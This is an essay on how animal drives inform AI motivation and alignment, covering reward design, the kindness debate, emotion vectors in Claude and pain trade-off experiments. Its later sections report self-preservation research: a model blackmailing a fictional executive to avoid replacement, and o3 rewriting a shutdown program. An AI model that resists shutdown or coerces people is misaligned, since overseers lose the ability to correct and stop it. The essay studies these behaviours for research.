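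He takes two main lessons from animals. First, evolution found good rewards only through an enormous number of failures. The animals alive today are the survivors, so they make the problem look easier than it was. Second, animals have many specialised rewards, such as those for feeding, mating and avoiding infection. If one general reward function were enough, he argues, animals would probably have evolved to use one.

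Byrnes replied that the first lesson provides no evidence either way, since evolution solves every problem by trial and error, including ones an engineer would find easy. He agrees with Miller that human rewards are numerous, but argues that the brain must combine them at some point, because a person deciding between the gym and the television ends up doing one of them. Miller's second lesson also has a gap, because an animal's many separate rewards may reflect how drives accumulated as selection built on what the animal already had, whereas engineers can start again.

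Cannell is much more optimistic. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he responds to the common argument that people invented contraception even though evolution selected them for passing on their genes. He argues that humans have done extraordinarily well for a great ape, measured by the number of copies of their genes. He adds that if intelligence usually led a species to abandon reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations that died out.

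Critics object that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large populations as such. For example, a gene that helps its carriers a little but harms everyone in the species can spread until every member has it, even if the population shrinks. By this standard, people who could raise more children and choose not to are departing from what selection favours. Cannell replies that humanity is still far from a failure on any reasonable measure. But he is judging the outcome so far, while his critics are judging whether people pursue what selection favours. Designers of a powerful AI system would want to know what goal it has, because a system can produce good results for a long time while pursuing a goal they didn't intend.

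Selection could also act on AI systems. In 2023, Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued that competition between developers will favour selfish systems, because AI systems vary, some do better than others, and developers copy the successful ones. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that selection by developers is closer to domestication. Breeders of dogs and cattle choose which animals reproduce, and have often chosen docile ones. Developers and their customers could similarly select for obedience, even in a fiercely competitive market. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about systems that copy themselves without human supervision, since selection would favour whatever helped those systems to survive and spread. Such systems could evolve drives of their own, which would then belong in a budget like the one for animals.

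### Whether evolution gave people an abstract goal

People who expect alignment to be difficult sometimes argue that evolution could only attach motives to things an animal can sense. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so they evolved tastes for sugar and sex instead, and those tastes stopped tracking fitness once conditions changed. Eli Tyre, in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, offers status as a counterexample and contrasts it with male sexual preferences. Men attracted to signs of youth and health usually stay attracted to a woman after learning that she is infertile, so they seem to be responding to the signs themselves. People don't seem to seek any fixed signs of status in this way.

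If genes can direct planning towards a learned concept, an engineer might be able to do the same. Tyre later wrote that he had argued the point badly. He thinks evolution failed to align people with genetic fitness, but that one explanation of this failure is wrong or incomplete. He doesn't think his example makes alignment easy.

If "status" is just a name for whatever people turned out to seek, as critics suggest, the example is less useful to developers, who have to choose a goal before they try to get it. A commenter added that planning for years towards a goal is different from having one precise goal. People also plan for years to have children. To check whether people aim precisely at status, someone would have to define status without referring to what people seek, which the commenter had not seen anyone do.

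Byrnes questions whether status-seeking involves a single concept. Suppose Bob wants to sit with the popular children at lunch and dreams at dinner of becoming a film star. An observer can call both status-seeking, but Bob may never connect them. His brain could find each prospect attractive for the same reason without any concept of status. On this account, the genes supply the approval reward described earlier, which depends on the similarity between "I am happy" and "you are happy". Byrnes says this mechanism works for some social goals but not for arbitrary concepts such as genetic fitness.

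Genes must act before the brain has learned its concepts, which is the difficulty Turner raised. Engineers can wait until a network is trained and then look for a concept inside it, as Sofroniew and colleagues have done for 171 emotions. Making a system value a concept is harder than finding it, though. A system trained to activate its representation of happy people might learn to do so in ways that leave people no happier.

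### Copying human social drives on purpose

Byrnes thinks researchers should work out how human social drives operate, partly because this might help them design the rewards of future AI systems. *Social drives 1* explains why a list of innate triggers would not be enough. Genes can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for one that has crawled behind the sofa. If the brain only learned to predict the detector's signal, a person could close their eyes and feel better, and would soon learn that hidden spiders are harmless. Byrnes proposes that a learned predictor also feeds into the reward itself, so that merely believing a spider is nearby is unpleasant. In the same way, thinking about a distant friend's suffering can hurt.

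To copy such a drive, engineers would need the innate detector, the predictor and the rule connecting them. The specification may still be fairly short, because the predictor learns its own contents. But an incomplete copy could be dangerous. In Byrnes's account, a person who sees a friend suffer can remove the unpleasant feeling by helping, but also by looking away, deciding that the friend is fine or coming to see the friend as an enemy. He suggests that one reason people don't always look away is that they like to think of themselves as people others would admire for their compassion. An AI system with the sympathy but without the reward from this self-image might learn to avoid finding out about suffering.

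The proposal therefore depends on motivational complexity as well as genetic complexity. If the drives balance one another, engineers can't just pick the attractive ones. Most of the circuits Byrnes describes are still hypothetical. The work on isolated mice shows that researchers can find the neurons behind a social need, but it took a large team to describe part of one drive in one species.

### Whether kindness depends on human history

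Nate Soares, who has written several essays on why alignment is difficult, doubts that AI systems will come to be kind just because they learn among people who reward kindness. *Niceness is unnatural* gives four reasons:

1. Kindness helped our ancestors to form alliances, but other traits could have done the same work, such as a reputation for honesty or motives that others can easily read.
2. Human kindness has many details, including how long patience lasts, which kinds of cheating people notice and how much of another person's goals they adopt. A mind that filled in these details differently might not be kind in any sense we would recognise.
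3. Empathy may depend on how human brains work. People may understand others with the same machinery they use to understand themselves, so imagining someone's pain triggers some of their own.
4. A system that reflects on its goals may remove its kindness as an inconsistency. If it cares only about people it can see, for example, it might extend this concern to everyone or drop it.

*Human Values Are Contingent*, from the online supplement to Soares and Yudkowsky's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, develops the third reason. Early humans could predict one another by using their own brains as a model. A network in training doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it can't work out that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining itself in the same situation.

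In the discussion of Soares's later post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano objects that a list of accidents in human history is weak evidence that kindness is rare. Humans are the only intelligent species we have observed, and they care at least slightly about what weaker creatures want. In Soares's summary of the objection, we might start from about a 50% chance that another kind of mind would do the same, and the accidents might reduce this to 10% but shouldn't reduce it to 0.1%. Christiano is arguing only for a small amount of kindness, and he still thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

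The disagreement depends partly on whether the accidents were all necessary. If kindness needs ten conditions, each with an independent probability of one half, it arises in about one case in a thousand. If any one of them is enough, it arises in all but about one case in a thousand. A list of ten things that contributed to human kindness fits both possibilities. Counting how many times kindness evolved independently could help to show which is right. If crows evolved the habit of comforting companions independently of mammals, at least one part of kindness doesn't need a mammal's brain or history, although comforting a companion is much less than caring about a powerless stranger.

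Christiano also points out that language models learn to imitate people who are often kind. This weakens the second of Soares's reasons, because human text contains much detail about patience, cheating and forgiveness. It weakens the fourth less, since a model could reproduce that detail without having anything inside that keeps it kind when it revises its own goals. Imitation may also introduce other motives. One commenter asked why a system with a trace of human concern for the weak wouldn't also have a trace of human pleasure in an enemy's suffering. Christiano accepts that an AI might care about people in ways that harm them, and disputes only the claim that it would be completely indifferent.

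### Emotion concepts in a language model

Sofroniew and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, looked for signs of imitated emotion inside its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They first had to find how the model represents each emotion:

1. They chose 171 emotion words, such as "happy" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, about characters who felt that emotion.
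2. They recorded the network's internal activity as it read each story, and averaged it over all the stories for one emotion.
3. They subtracted the average for all the emotions, leaving a pattern specific to one. They call this pattern an emotion vector.
4. They removed the main kinds of variation that also appeared in emotionally neutral text.

The emotion vectors responded to meaning as well as to words. For example, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller, raising only the dose from safe to dangerous changed which vectors were active.

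The researchers then paired each of 64 activities with every other and asked the model which it would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders. They converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players by their results. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to rate higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to rate lower (−0.74).

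To test whether the vectors affected the choices, the researchers added them to the network's activations while it read about half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity's chance of being chosen over a previously equal rival would go from 50% to about 77% with "blissful" and about 15% with "hostile".

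In another experiment, the model acted as an email assistant at a fictional company and learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that this rose to 72% when the researchers strengthened "desperate" and suppressed "calm", and fell to zero when they did the opposite.

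These experiments resemble the ones that switched on hunger neurons in mice. They show that an internal quantity affects several behaviours, as thirst does in a rat, and are much better evidence of this than behaviour alone. But they don't show whose emotion the quantity represents. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a fictional character or to the user. Emotion words would also affect a system that only predicts text, because characters in stories act desperately when they are described as desperate. Sofroniew and colleagues call what they found "functional emotions" and say that these don't imply any feeling.

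The vectors also do not behave quite like a drive. A rat stays thirsty while it attends to something else, but Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence that the assistant's emotional state persists in the network's activity. The vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, though the model can use information from earlier points to infer what a character feels.

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross accept that an AI system could have emotions without a body or conscious feelings. They would expect an emotion to temporarily reorganise how the system processes information, as fear narrows a person's attention and speeds up decisions. They argue that Claude's emotion vectors only change what it writes, because the structure of the network's calculation is the same for every word. They also doubt that a consistent vector for fear is a real emotion, since brain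 activity during human fear varies widely between people and occasions.

The first of these objections needs an experiment, and researchers could test it directly. The structure of the calculation is fixed, but the weight the network gives each earlier word depends on the text, so an emotion vector might narrow the network's attention without changing that structure. The second objection is weaker because each vector is an average over 1,200 stories, which would produce a single pattern for fear even if the network's activity differed considerably from one story to the next.

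### Trading points against pain

Animals often give up some of one thing to avoid another, and researchers treat this as evidence that the animals compare the two using a common internal quantity. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel (2009) gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells and found that the crabs were less likely to leave a preferred kind of shell. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, adapted this idea for nine language models.

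The researchers told each of nine models to get as many points as possible by choosing 1, 2 or 3, and the model received the number of points it chose. When there was no penalty, all nine models chose 3 in all 50 runs. The researchers then told the models that choosing 3 would also bring "a momentary feeling of pain". They varied its intensity, either on a scale from 1 to 10 or in words from "extremely mild" to "excruciating", and ran each version 50 times. The prompts only described the pain, and nothing happened to a model that chose 3.

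On the numerical scale, six of the nine models chose 3 less often as the pain increased. Three of them (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+) mostly chose 3 when the pain was low and mostly avoided 3 when the pain was above some threshold. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each extra unit of pain cut the odds of choosing 3 by 94%. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain however mild it was.

The results were less orderly when the scale used words. Only two models made a clear trade-off, and one of them, Command R+, went back to choosing 3 when the pain was "excruciating". Claude 3 Opus refused to play in 78% of runs with "extremely intense" pain but in only 8% with "excruciating" pain. In a separate version that offered pleasure for choosing 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the points instead. If one internal quantity set the value of these stipulated feelings, the worst pain should have had the largest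 effect. The reversals at "excruciating" suggest that at least some of the models were responding to particular words.

Keeling and colleagues conclude that some models have a detailed representation of how pain and pleasure motivate people. They don't present the game as a test of whether a model can suffer.

The main rival explanation is what Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch called the gaming problem in 2023. Models learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of how people in pain behave, and developers also train them to respond in ways people like. A model can therefore produce the behaviour that researchers treat as a sign of feeling, whether or not it has the feeling, and without trying to deceive anyone. This explanation doesn't apply to a hermit crab's choices, because hermit crabs don't learn from human descriptions of pain.

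As with widespread drives, the strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the behaviour is with the motive than without it. Suppose a crab has an 80% chance of making the trade-off if it has the motive and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Seeing the trade-off then multiplies the odds of the motive by 8. If a language model has a 95% chance of making it with the motive and a 90% chance without, the odds rise by only about 6%. Repeating the test a thousand times doesn't help much, because the same training explains every result.

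Researchers need a behaviour or an internal state that training on human text wouldn't produce. *Functional Emotion Without Character* suggests looking for structure that follows the system's own history and circumstances and that human emotion concepts can't fully explain. For example, researchers could let a model fail at a long series of tasks, remove every mention of the failures from the text it can see, and test whether anything inside it still differs. Little could differ in an ordinary language model, because its parameters don't change while it is in use. A simpler control for Keeling's game would be to tell the model that another player will feel the pain. If the model still made the same choices, they would be poor evidence that it was avoiding pain of its own.

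### Resisting shutdown

Self-preservation is harder to interpret because all three routes could produce it. Human text is full of characters who try to stay alive, training can reward finishing tasks, and a system that can plan may predict that shutdown would stop it from finishing. In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of easy maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next one. OpenAI's o3 model prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, for example by rewriting the shutdown program. It still prevented the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs when instructed to allow it.

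Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, thought the models might simply be confused about which instruction mattered more, solving the problems or allowing the shutdown. When they told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. But in Palisade's later tests, some newer models interfered with the shutdown in as many as 97% of runs under certain instructions. How often they did so depended on the wording, including how strongly it suggested that the model's survival was at stake.

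A model with a strong drive to survive should resist shutdown whatever its task. If it is only protecting the task, it should stop resisting once the task is finished or no longer matters, as a rat may stop pressing a lever for sugar it no longer wants. Experimenters could let the models solve every problem before warning them of the shutdown. If the models still resisted, protecting the task would be a less likely explanation, though they might be imitating characters who want to live. Retraining a model on text without such characters could test that, but would be very expensive for a large model.

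Researchers also have to judge motives outside such controlled tests. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the actions, written reasoning and cooperation of a group of AI agents to infer what had motivated them in a real incident. Ethologists never have an animal's written reasoning. But language models also learn from people how to explain an action, so the gaming problem applies to their explanations as well as their choices.
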